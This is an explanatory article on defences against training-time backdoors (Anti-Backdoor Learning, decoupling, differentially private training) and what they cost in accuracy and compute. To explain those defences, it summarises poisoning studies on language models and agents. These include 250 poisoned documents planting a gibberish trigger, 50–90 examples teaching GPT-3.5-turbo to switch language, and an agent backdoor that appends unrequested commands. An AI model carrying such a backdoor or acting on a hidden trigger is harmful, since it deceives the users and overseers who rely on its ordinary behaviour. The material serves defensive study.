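# What training-time backdoor defences cost in generalisation and compute

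## What is a training-time backdoor defence, and what can it cost?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model learns from tampered training data and shows only when a particular pattern appears in its input. A training-time backdoor defence changes the training or fine-tuning procedure to try to stop the model from learning that behaviour. The defence acts on the same examples and weights that the model uses to learn its legitimate task, so it can lower performance on ordinary inputs. It also usually adds computation.

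### A small example

Suppose a company trains a traffic-sign classifier on 50,000 labelled photographs, some from an outside supplier. Someone at the supplier pastes a yellow square onto 500 photographs of assorted signs and changes their labels to "speed limit". The model learns to classify signs from the other 49,500 photographs, but it also learns from these 500 that a yellow square means "speed limit". It will classify an ordinary stop sign correctly, but if the same sign has a yellow sticker on it, the model will classify it as a speed limit sign.

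The yellow square is the trigger: the pattern, word or feature that activates the backdoor. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, here 500 out of 50,000, or 1%. Two further numbers describe the trained model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on unseen test inputs that carry no trigger, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give definitions that come to this:

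$$\text{poisoning rate}=\frac{M}{N},\qquad \text{clean accuracy}=\Pr[f(x)=y],\qquad \text{attack success rate}=\Pr[f(T(x))=y^*]$$

Here M of the N training examples carry poison, f is the model, x a test input with correct label y, T(x) the same input with the trigger added, and y* the attacker's chosen label. If the classifier reads 9,400 of 10,000 new photographs correctly, its clean accuracy is 94%. If the company then adds the yellow square to 9,000 photographs of other signs and the model calls 8,910 of them speed limits, the attack success rate is 99%. (Photographs that really show a speed limit don't belong in the second test, since they would count as successes without any backdoor.)

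Clean accuracy is almost useless for detecting a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) trained language models from scratch with and without poison. At their largest size, 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model.

### Fine-tuning, and why it is exposed

Few organisations train a large model from nothing. Most take a checkpoint, meaning the saved weights of a model that someone else has already trained, and continue training it on a smaller data set for their own purpose. This is fine-tuning. In full fine-tuning every weight can change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method: the engineer freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

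$$W = W_0 + BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{n_{out}\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times n_{in}}$$

The correction has r(n_in + n_out) trainable numbers, compared with n_in × n_out in the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a rank r of 8 and a width of 4,096 on both sides, which means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or one in 256. This saves a lot of memory because the usual optimisers also store running averages for every number they train. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a threefold cut in GPU memory for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

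Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on the amounts of data typical of this stage, if the engineer gets a few details right, and falls behind only on data sets that exceed the adapter's capacity. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing that work, puts LoRA's compute at about 67% of that for full fine-tuning. For many users, then, a LoRA run is the sensible baseline for measuring a defence's effect on generalisation and compute. A defence that has to compute and store updates for all the original weights loses much of LoRA's savings.

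Poison can reach a fine-tuned model through the fine-tuning data or through the checkpoint. Fine-tuning data often come from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of poisoning public web pages. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, point out that anyone can upload weights or LoRA adapters to a public repository, and that users adopt them based on benchmark scores. Backdoors in checkpoints can survive further training. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 4-billion-parameter model's pretraining text, then put the model through three stages of entirely clean training. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the model still issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string. A defence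 that searches the fine-tuning data for suspect examples can't help in such a case, because those data are clean.

### How much poison an attacker needs

Researchers used to describe attacks by their poisoning rate, the share of training data that is poisoned, which implies that a larger data set needs proportionally more poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on more text, roughly 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter, while the number of poisoned documents stayed at 100, 250 or 500. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model,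 rose by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger phrase followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface to switch from English to German on a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the attack success rate above 80%, whether the data set held 1,000, 10,000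 or 100,000 examples. That is 5–9% of the smallest data set but less than 0.1% of the largest.

The training settings mattered much more than the quantity of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering GPT-3.5-turbo's learning-rate multiplier (which scales the size of each update to the weights) from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for the backdoor to take hold from 20 to 90. When the Llama model was trained on all the poisoned examples early and only clean data afterwards, the backdoor eventually almost disappeared. Whoever controls training therefore has some influence over whether a backdoor takes hold, and training-time defences rely on that influence.

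The number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant across data set sizes, but that doesn't mean 250 documents can plant any behaviour. Anthropic, which helped run the study, describes its scope as simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours. Pallakonda and colleagues tried to plant a more elaborate backdoor, which makes an agent add an unrequested command to the one the user asked for, in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. The number of poisoned examples again mattered and their share of the data did not, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750, even when poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor had to survive a long course of clean training, found that its success dropped sharply as they reduced the poisoned data. The base model also matters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a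 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same family, though several of the paper's settings were run only once.

Extra clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers that another model had written under instructions to answer in German. Each request carried the user name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered in German 72% of the time if Michael appeared in the prompt, and never otherwise. A small classifier of handwritten digits behaved similarly. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of the same digits without the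 patch increased how often the classifier misread other patched digits as 7 from 9.8% to 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues attribute this to the contrast between clean and poisoned examples. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so nothing in those examples alone ties the odd behaviour to the trigger rather than the task. Clean examples show the same task without the trigger or the odd behaviour. The fine-tuning sets of Souly and colleagues already contained a similar contrast, since they included equal numbers of harmful requests with and without the trigger, and the model was trained to refuse those without it. That may be why more clean data made so little difference there.

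The poisoning rate is therefore a poor guide to danger, and diluting poisoned examples with clean data does not protect the model. If 90 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, any defence that alters or removes even 1% of the data will mostly affect legitimate examples.

### Where a defence can act

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 defence papers, sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after training. It puts online defences, which run while the model is in use, in a separate category.

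| Stage | What the defender does | What the defender must control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | Screens or alters the data; chooses a safer architecture or starting point | The data set and the training set-up |
| During training | Changes how the model learns from the data | The data, the weights, the settings and the training procedure itself |
| After training | Inspects the finished model; repairs it if necessary | The weights, for any repair |
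| At inference | Checks inputs or actions as they occur | The live traffic |

Training-time defences require more control over training than other defences do. A customer who fine-tunes a model through a provider's interface can screen the data beforehand and test the model afterwards, but can't change the training procedure, so only the provider can run a training-time defence. Souly and colleagues could not even determine which fine-tuning method OpenAI's interface used.

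Checks at inference need far less access, but they add overhead every time the model is used. Pallakonda and colleagues' agent monitor needs only the commands the agent issues. It caught every instance of the one malicious command they tested, wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, and added about half a second per command on average. A training-time defence adds overhead once per training run, but any accuracy the model loses as a result is lost for as long as it is in service.

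### Three meanings of generalisation

Papers on backdoor defence use "generalisation" to mean different things. Most often it means clean accuracy, defined above as accuracy on unseen clean inputs. In the traffic-sign example, if a defence discards photographs of a rare sign because they look suspicious, the model will misread new photographs of that sign.

With language models a second meaning becomes important: whether the model keeps abilities that the fine-tuning task doesn't exercise. A model fine-tuned to answer customer complaints should still be able to do arithmetic, and a test set of complaints won't reveal whether it can. Souly and colleagues measured such losses for their Llama model on 100 questions per benchmark, with no defence in use:

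| Benchmark | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy (school science), correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science), correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (physical common sense), correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest (harmless questions that sound harmful), refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

Each of these results comes from a single model, and part of the drop arose because the fine-tuned models often explained an answer instead of giving its letter. Souly and colleagues suspect that the poisoned model's scores fell less because its training data were more varied. Even so, an evaluator who added a defence to this recipe and compared the result with the original model would wrongly blame the defence for a 45-point drop on ARC-Easy that fine-tuning causes by itself. The right comparison is with a model fine-tuned on the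 same data by the same recipe without the defence.

Researchers also say that a defence "generalises" when it works against attacks it was not designed for. Abbasi and colleagues note, for instance, that many older methods stop a fixed patch but struggle with triggers that change from one image to the next. This kind of generalisation is part of the security a defender gains. The generalisation costs discussed here are losses in the model's clean accuracy and abilities.

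### What the defender pays

Papers report lost accuracy, in both senses just described, more often than any other drawback of these defences. Compute overhead is the extra time, memory or arithmetic a defence needs compared with ordinary training on the same hardware. It can come from additional passes over the data, a second model trained alongside the main one, or separate calculations for each example.

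Many defences also need trusted clean data, meaning examples that the defender knows to be free of poison. Abad and colleagues describe access to such data as a standard assumption in the field. Somebody has to collect and check the data, and the check has to be thorough, because 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo.

Most defences also have settings to tune, such as how many examples to treat as suspect or how tightly to restrict the model's learning. The best values depend on the attack, which the defender knows nothing about, and trying another value can mean another full training run. A defender who doesn't know the trigger also can't measure the attack success rate, only clean accuracy. Tuning on clean accuracy alone will tend to favour the setting that interferes least with training, and at that setting the defence may do very little.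 The defender can instead plant test backdoors and tune against those, but this takes more runs, and the real attack may not resemble them.

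## Why does setting aside suspect examples reduce accuracy?

Some training-time defences try to identify poisoned examples while the model is still learning and treat them differently from the rest. The defender doesn't know which examples are poisoned, or whether any are, so the defence has to infer this from how the model responds to each one. Some legitimate examples will look suspicious. The accuracy lost depends on how many do, and on whether the defence discards them, keeps them without their labels, or trains the model to get them wrong.

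### How Anti-Backdoor Learning works

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) trains the model to get suspect examples wrong. It grew out of the observation that models learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with each of nine attacks in turn. Under every attack, the loss, which measures how badly a model's prediction fits the label, fell faster on the poisoned images. For six of the nine attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was close to zero after two epochs (passes through the data). This makes sense because one pattern that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than the many features that distinguish a cat from a dog.

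Li and colleagues found that stopping after a few epochs and removing the images with the lowest loss doesn't work as a defence. Some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, and some attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so the ones that remain can be enough for the attack to succeed. Waiting longer doesn't help, because by then many clean images have a low loss too. ABL therefore changes the loss function to keep the losses of clean and poisoned images apart.

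For a single example the loss is ℓ = −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the example's label. In its first stage ABL minimises the following average over the whole data set D:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LGA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(\ell(f(x),y)-\gamma\big)\cdot \ell(f(x),y)\Big]$$

While an example's loss is above the threshold γ, the sign is positive and training proceeds as usual. Once the loss falls below γ, the sign turns negative and minimising the expression pushes the loss back up, which Li and colleagues call local gradient ascent. They set γ to 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the labelled class, so the model's confidence on clean images stays around that level. Poisoned images fall below the threshold because their loss drops much faster.

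The rule also raises the loss of poisoned images, so it isn't obvious that they should still end up with the lowest loss. The best evidence that they do comes from Li and colleagues, who tested BadNets, an attack that stamps a small fixed pattern on images and changes their labels. They examined the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs. With the threshold at 0.5, all 500 were poisoned. Without the threshold, only 26% were, so about 370 were clean.

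After this stage ABL sets aside the examples with the lowest loss. The share it sets aside is the isolation rate. Training then continues with a different loss, in which D̂_b is the isolated set and D̂_c is everything else:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GGA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \hat D_c}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \hat D_b}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

The minus sign means that training raises the loss on the isolated examples while lowering it on the others. This is unlearning, which is further training that makes a model stop reproducing chosen examples. Li and colleagues call it global gradient ascent because no threshold limits the increase in loss.

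Training ran for 100 epochs, with a switch of stages at epoch 20 and an isolation rate of 1%. After the switch, the model trained normally on the full data set for 60 epochs to recover accuracy, then unlearned the isolated images for the last 20. This was gentler than the 80 epochs of unlearning that the formulas suggest. The learning rate for unlearning was 0.0001, a thousandth of the starting rate.

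On CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, ABL cut the average attack success rate over ten attacks from 97.7% to 7.7% by isolating and unlearning only 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images. This works because all the poisoned images share the same link between trigger and label, so breaking the link on some of them breaks it on the rest. Discarding images instead of unlearning them requires removing far more data. When Li and colleagues discarded the isolated 1% under BadNets and retrained from scratch, the attack success rate stayed at 100%. They had to discard 20% of the data to bring it down to 11%.

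### What happens when the isolated examples are clean

ABL sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, whether or not any of them are poisoned. If all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images are clean, the model unlearns 500 good images. Raising the isolation rate to 20% increases that to 10,000.

Some poison in the data reduces the number of good images that ABL unlearns, but only as far as there is poison to find. Even if the ranking is perfect and every poisoned image has a lower loss than every clean one, the number of clean images in the isolated set is the quota minus the number of poisoned images, or zero if that is negative. For 50,000 images this gives:

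| Poisoned images in the data | Clean images unlearned at 1% isolation | At 5% | At 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 500 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 450 | 2,450 | 9,950 |
| 500 | 0 | 2,000 | 9,500 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

These are best cases. Li and colleagues mostly tested ABL on data from the bottom row, where there are ten poisoned images for every place in the 1% quota. ABL still worked well in their test with 500 poisoned images, exactly enough to fill the quota. If an attacker needs only 50 images, the second row applies, and at least nine in ten of the unlearned images are legitimate.

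Unlearning a clean image does more harm than discarding it. Each of the two terms in the second loss function is an average over its own set of images, so when ABL isolates 500 images and keeps 49,500, each isolated image has 99 times the weight of a retained one. Unlearning also doesn't slow down by itself as ordinary training does. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's score for the labelled class is q − 1, where q is the probability the model assigns to that class. In ordinary training, q approaches 1, so the slope approaches zero and the updates shrink. In unlearning, q approaches 0 and the slope approaches −1, its greatest magnitude, so the updates continue until the run ends or the effect of other examples offsets them.

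ABL's choice of images reduces accuracy further, because it selects those with the lowest loss. In a clean data set, these are the easiest for the model to classify, often the clearest pictures of their class. ABL then trains the model not to classify a typical aeroplane as an aeroplane, while thousands of similar aeroplanes in the retained set train it to do so.

Li and colleagues measured the trade-off by varying the isolation rate from 1% to 20% on CIFAR-10 poisoned with six attacks. Higher rates made the attacks much less successful, because the model had more poisoned images to unlearn from, but they also reduced clean accuracy. Rates below 5% worked reasonably well against all six attacks. Because only 10% of the data was poisoned, at least half of the images isolated at the 20% rate must have been clean.

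Discarding seems to reduce accuracy much less by comparison. Li and colleagues discarded 20% of the data under the BadNets attack, including at least 5,000 clean images, and retrained on the other 40,000 images. Clean accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 85.4% for the undefended model. But CIFAR-10 has thousands of images per class, and a data set with a few dozen photographs of a rare traffic sign would have fewer to spare. A defender who discards data must also catch nearly all the poisoned images, which is why ABL uses unlearning instead.

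ABL can lower accuracy even when every example it isolates is poisoned. With half of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it reduced clean accuracy by between 1.9 and 5.3 points under four attacks. About 24,500 poisoned images remained in the supposedly clean set. The model kept learning the backdoor from them while unlearning it from the 500 isolated images, and that conflict probably accounts for some of the loss. The first stage, which holds losses near the threshold, also reduces accuracy. Running it until epoch 40 instead of epoch 20 lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 to 2.5 points at the usual 10% poisoning rate.

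### Conflicting measurements of ABL on clean data

A defender who suspects poison may be wrong, so it matters what ABL does to a model trained on clean data. Li and colleagues reported small losses on three data sets:

| Data set | Accuracy without ABL | Accuracy with ABL | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.12% | 88.41% | 0.71 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs, 43 classes) | 97.87% | 96.41% | 1.46 |
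| Subset of ImageNet (12 classes) | 89.93% | 88.31% | 1.62 |

Accuracy on traffic signs falls by 1.46 percentage points, which increases the share of signs that the model misreads by more than two-thirds, from 2.13% to 3.59%.

Later measurements disagree with these and with each other. *Trap and Replace* (2022), a paper about a different defence, reports a considerable drop in accuracy when ABL runs on clean data and suggests that the original work may have used different settings. But in the 2025 review by Abad and colleagues, accuracy with ABL was about 79.9% on CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR with 100 classes), close to the average for undefended models.

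The worst results come from *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), which applied eight defences to clean twins. A clean twin is trained with the same recipe and seed as a poisoned model, but its training data includes at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant the backdoor. ABL reduced accuracy by more than 20 points in 41 of 50 twins. In the BadNets experiments, it reduced the twins' average accuracy by 33.2 points, from 93.7% to about 60.5%.

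The poisoned models in the same experiments lost only 9.4 points, so ABL reduced accuracy over three times as much in the twins, which had almost nothing wrong with them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to false positives, because a twin has no real poison for ABL to isolate and ABL unlearns clean data instead. Their results for a second attack, Blended, fit this explanation. Blended mixes the trigger faintly into the whole image, and Li and colleagues had already suspected that such triggers are harder to isolate because they resemble natural patterns. Under this attack, the poisoned models lost 20.3 points and the twins 27.8. The gap was much smaller, as it should be if ABL was isolating many clean images in both groups.

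The disagreement with Li and colleagues is harder to explain. The two CIFAR-10 experiments differ in several ways:

| | Li and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | WideResNet-16-1 | PreAct-ResNet18 |
| Poisoned images in the data | None | Ten |
| Version of ABL | Their own | The one in BackdoorBench, a public benchmark |
| Runs | One figure, with no spread | 11 seeds |
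| Accuracy lost | 0.71 points | 33.2 points (95% interval 29.1 to 37.3) |

The ten poisoned images are very unlikely to be responsible, because the accuracy losses changed by at most 0.35 points when Xu and colleagues repeated some measurements without poisoned images. Luck doesn't explain the gap either. Nine of the 50 twins avoided destruction, so if every clean model had the same 18% chance of avoiding it, good results on all three data sets would happen about six times in a thousand. Luck could more easily explain the CIFAR-100 result, since Xu and colleagues note that the main results in that review come from single runs.

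The remaining possible causes are the network and the details of the procedure. WideResNet-16-1 has only about 0.2 million parameters, compared with roughly 11 million for PreAct-ResNet18, so the two may respond differently to the same unlearning. The strength of the unlearning seems a likelier cause. Li and colleagues trained normally for 60 epochs before unlearning, then used a tiny learning rate. Because gradient ascent doesn't slow down by itself, a somewhat higher rate or a longer final stage could turn an accuracy loss of less than a point into a collapse. Gentle unlearning can still remove a backdoor because 500 images with the same trigger all push the model in the same direction, while 500 assorted clean images push it in many. This explanation is only a hypothesis. Li and colleagues varied the threshold, the switching epoch and the isolation rate only on poisoned data, so their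 experiments don't test it.

The original figures may also understate how much accuracy is lost with ABL. Li and colleagues trained their undefended poisoned models without data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the images that usually improve accuracy on new ones), because augmentation can weaken an attack. They did use it in ABL's 60-epoch middle stage. This probably helps explain why models trained with ABL were 1.2 points more accurate on average than undefended ones on poisoned CIFAR-10. If the undefended clean model was also trained without augmentation, ABL's true accuracy loss on clean data was more than 0.71 points.

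Xu and colleagues' results all come from one implementation of ABL. The researchers cite a published loss of 47.5 points for ABL on a poisoned model, which appears in two other papers, but those papers share several authors and one of them is the BackdoorBench paper itself. This evidence is enough to conclude that the BackdoorBench version of ABL is dangerous on clean data, but not that every version is. There is no single figure for how much accuracy ABL loses on clean data, and small changes in procedure may make the difference between losing one point and losing thirty.

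A model that has lost most of its ability can look successfully defended if only the attack success rate is measured, because it no longer responds reliably to the trigger and the rate is low. In the same set of experiments, Xu and colleagues had to exclude seven of ABL's runs on poisoned models for this reason.

### Keeping the images but not the labels

Decoupling-based backdoor defence (DBD), introduced in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022), avoids unlearning. An image classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a small classifier, which turns those numbers into a label. After ordinary training on poisoned data, the poisoned images form a tight cluster of their own in feature space. Huang and colleagues attribute this to training both parts together on the labels, which encourages the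 extractor to pick out the trigger. DBD splits training into three stages to prevent this.

In the first stage the defender removes every label and trains only the feature extractor, by self-supervised learning. In the version Huang and colleagues studied, the program makes two randomly altered copies of each image and trains the extractor to give the two copies similar features and other images different ones. With w_c for the extractor's weights, this amounts to

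$$w_c^*=\arg\min_{w_c}\sum_{x\in D}\mathcal{L}_1(x;w_c)$$

This expression contains no labels, so the extractor can't learn to associate the trigger with the attacker's label. The random alterations also damage many triggers. The extractor therefore places a stop sign with a yellow square on it near other stop signs.

In the second stage the defender freezes the extractor, restores all the labels, and trains only the classifier's weights w_f:

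$$w_f^*=\arg\min_{w_f}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathcal{L}_2\big(f_{[w_c^*,\,w_f]}(x),\,y\big)$$

The stop sign with the yellow square now has the features of a stop sign and the label "speed limit". This resembles a labelling mistake, so the classifier's loss on it stays high. DBD therefore treats the examples with the lowest loss as trustworthy and those with the highest as suspect, the opposite of ABL. The first stage makes this possible by removing the shortcut that lets an ordinary model learn poisoned examples quickly. Huang and colleagues also used a version of the loss designed for mislabelled data, which widened the gap in loss between clean and poisoned images.

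In the third stage, the defender keeps the labels of a chosen percentage of the most credible examples and removes the labels from the rest. The defender then trains the whole network, including the extractor, on both groups using semi-supervised learning, which uses the labelled images in the normal way and also learns from the unlabelled ones.

The frozen extractor reduces accuracy because it was trained without class labels. Self-supervised training teaches it to distinguish images, which isn't quite the same as distinguishing classes. Two speed limit signs that differ in a single digit may have almost the same features if the extractor relies mainly on shape and colour. The small classifier sees only these features, so it can't recover a distinction that the extractor has dropped. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a frozen extractor is less accurate on clean inputs than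 one trained normally. In the second stage, poisoned images also act as outliers that pull the classifier towards wrong labels. The third stage is meant to address both weaknesses by unfreezing the extractor and training it on examples with credible labels.

The third stage also reduces accuracy, because the labels it deletes carry information. If the defender trusts half of a clean set of 50,000 images, the other 25,000 lose their labels, which were correct apart from ordinary mistakes. Hard images, such as a sign in fog, an unusual breed of dog or a member of a class with few examples, are more likely to lose their labels because they have a high loss. The model would learn the most about the boundaries between classes from these labels. Semi-supervised learning recovers some of this information from the images themselves, often by treating the model's own confident guesses as labels, but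 those guesses are least reliable on hard images.

Wrongly flagging clean images is still likely to do less damage in DBD than in ABL. A flagged clean image stays in DBD's training set and can still improve the extractor, and the defence never trains the model to reject the image's true label. Huang and colleagues say they aim only to keep poisoned images out of the trusted group, not to separate clean from poisoned images accurately, which makes a large number of false positives part of the design. The result is a steadier loss of accuracy on hard and rare cases rather than a possible collapse, and an average over the whole test set can hide that loss.

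### Isolation during fine-tuning

ABL and DBD both train a classifier from scratch. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has good features for many legitimate tasks, so it may learn clean examples almost as fast as poisoned ones. If so, ABL is less able to separate the two by learning speed, and more clean examples end up in the isolated set.

Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning, a method from 2024, protects vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, while a user fine-tunes them on data that may contain poison. The defender first fine-tunes a separate, shallow transformer so that its predictions have high confidence on poisoned images and low confidence on clean ones. The main model then trains as normal on the images that get low-confidence predictions. Images that get high-confidence predictions go into a separate set, which the main model unlearns by gradient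 ascent between its ordinary updates.

The gate filters examples by confidence and does not have to remove a fixed share, so on clean data it could in principle let nearly everything through if the shallow model keeps its confidence low on easy clean images. When the shallow model is too confident about a clean image, the main model loses that image as a training example and then trains against it, as in ABL. Losing the example should matter less for a pretrained model, which gains less from each fine-tuning example. However, the unlearning can do more harm, because gradient ascent can damage features from pretraining that the fine-tuning data are too narrow to restore.

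## Why does limiting what a model can learn reduce accuracy?

Some training-time defences change how the model learns from every example, rather than picking out suspect ones, in the hope that it will learn the main task but not the backdoor. They limit what the model learns from poisoned examples because those examples are rare, because the model learns them late, or because they depend on a small detail. Some legitimate examples have the same properties, so these defences can lower accuracy without flagging any of them.

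### Differentially private training

Differential privacy is a guarantee that the result of a computation reveals almost nothing about whether any one record was in the data. Let M be a training algorithm, and let d and d′ be two data sets that differ in one example. The guarantee requires that, for every set S of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(d)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S]+\delta$$

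A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Researchers developed differential privacy to protect people whose records are in a data set. Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, applied it to backdoors because if no single example can change the model much, a single poisoned example can't either.

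The usual method is DP-SGD, a modification of ordinary gradient training. For each example in a batch, the program computes a gradient gᵢ, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss on that example. Ordinary training averages these gradients. DP-SGD first shortens, or clips, any gradient longer than a bound C, then adds random noise to the sum:

$$\bar g_i=g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right),\qquad \tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\bar g_i+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

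Here B is the number of examples in the batch and σ sets the amount of noise.

Take a batch of 100 traffic-sign photographs and a model with only two weights. The shape weight responds to outlines that most signs share, and the square weight responds to yellow squares. Each of 99 ordinary photographs has the gradient (0.5, 0). The remaining photograph is poisoned. The model still reads it as a stop sign although its label is "speed limit", so its gradient is large, at (0, 20). With C = 1 and σ = 1, the update works out as follows:

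| | Shape weight | Square weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average gradient in ordinary training | 0.495 | 0.200 |
| Average gradient after clipping | 0.495 | 0.010 |
| Typical size of the noise | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Clipping reduces the poisoned photograph's influence to a twentieth of its original size, and the added noise is as large as what remains. The ordinary photographs lose little influence, because their combined gradient is about 50 times as large as the noise.

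Every number in the table would be the same if the poisoned photograph were a genuine one of a rare tram-crossing sign and the second weight responded to the tram symbol. The model hasn't learned this sign yet, so the gradient is again (0, 20). DP-SGD limits a large gradient whatever the reason for its size. If ten photographs in the batch shared the feature, they would together contribute 0.100, or ten times the noise. DP-SGD therefore makes it harder for the model to learn a legitimate class with 50 photographs than a backdoor planted in 10% of the data.

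The formal guarantee also weakens as the number of poisoned examples grows. Its factor of e^ε applies to a change of one example, and for c examples it grows to e^(cε). With ε = 1 and 50 poisoned examples, the factor is about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large to guarantee anything. Du and colleagues' theorem about outliers contains the same term, and they conclude that more outliers require a smaller ε, which means more noise. Researchers are still looking for useful guarantees of this kind, as in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026).

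### How much accuracy DP-SGD loses

Du and colleagues tested DP-SGD on MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. They inverted four pixels in the corner of some images and raised those images' labels by one, so that a 3 became a 4. With 1% of the images poisoned, ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 98.95% and an attack success rate of 97.12%. Clipping without noise cut the attack success rate to 0.35% and clean accuracy to 97.84%. Adding noise made little further difference. With clipping, the model misread about twice as many clean digits as with ordinary training, though Du and colleagues call the 1.1-point loss of accuracy small.

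MNIST is a very easy test. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences in their review had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but even between these two, the results of differentially private training can differ greatly. In *Trap and Replace*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) tested this training against ten backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy averaged 25.1%, compared with about 89% without a defence, and the attacks still succeeded 69.8% of the time. On German traffic signs, clean accuracy fell from 96.4% to 14.9%.

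Part of this collapse probably comes from the settings. Wang and colleagues searched noise levels σ between 0.5 and 10, so they didn't test clipping without noise, which had worked on MNIST. Noise at that level can be larger than the whole update. DP-SGD adds independent noise to every weight, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. The network in this test, WideResNet-16-1, has 0.2 million weights, so σ = 0.5 gives noise about 224 units long. If a batch holds 256 images, as in Wang and colleagues' ordinary training, the clipped gradients add up to at most 256 units, and only when they all point in the same direction. The attacks probably survived because poisoned images weren't rare. They made up 10% of the images, or about 25 in each batch of 256.

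Lighter noise preserves accuracy but may not stop the attack. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 against Witches' Brew, a poisoning attack that makes a model misclassify one chosen image without needing a trigger. At a noise level of 0.01, the model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, but the attack still succeeded in 77% of runs, compared with 90% without the defence. At 0.05, the attack succeeded in only 1% of runs, but the model lost 10.5 percentage points. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the poison to survive it, raised the success rate at 0.05 to 40%.

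### Why rare examples matter for generalisation

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that a model can lose considerable accuracy by ignoring one-off examples. In his account, natural data contain a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones, many of which appear only once in a training set. A learner can't tell whether such an example is a mistake or the only specimen of a kind that will turn up again. It therefore does best to memorise both, since a genuine rare example helps with every later input of that kind. The memorised mistakes usually do little harm because nothing like them recurs.

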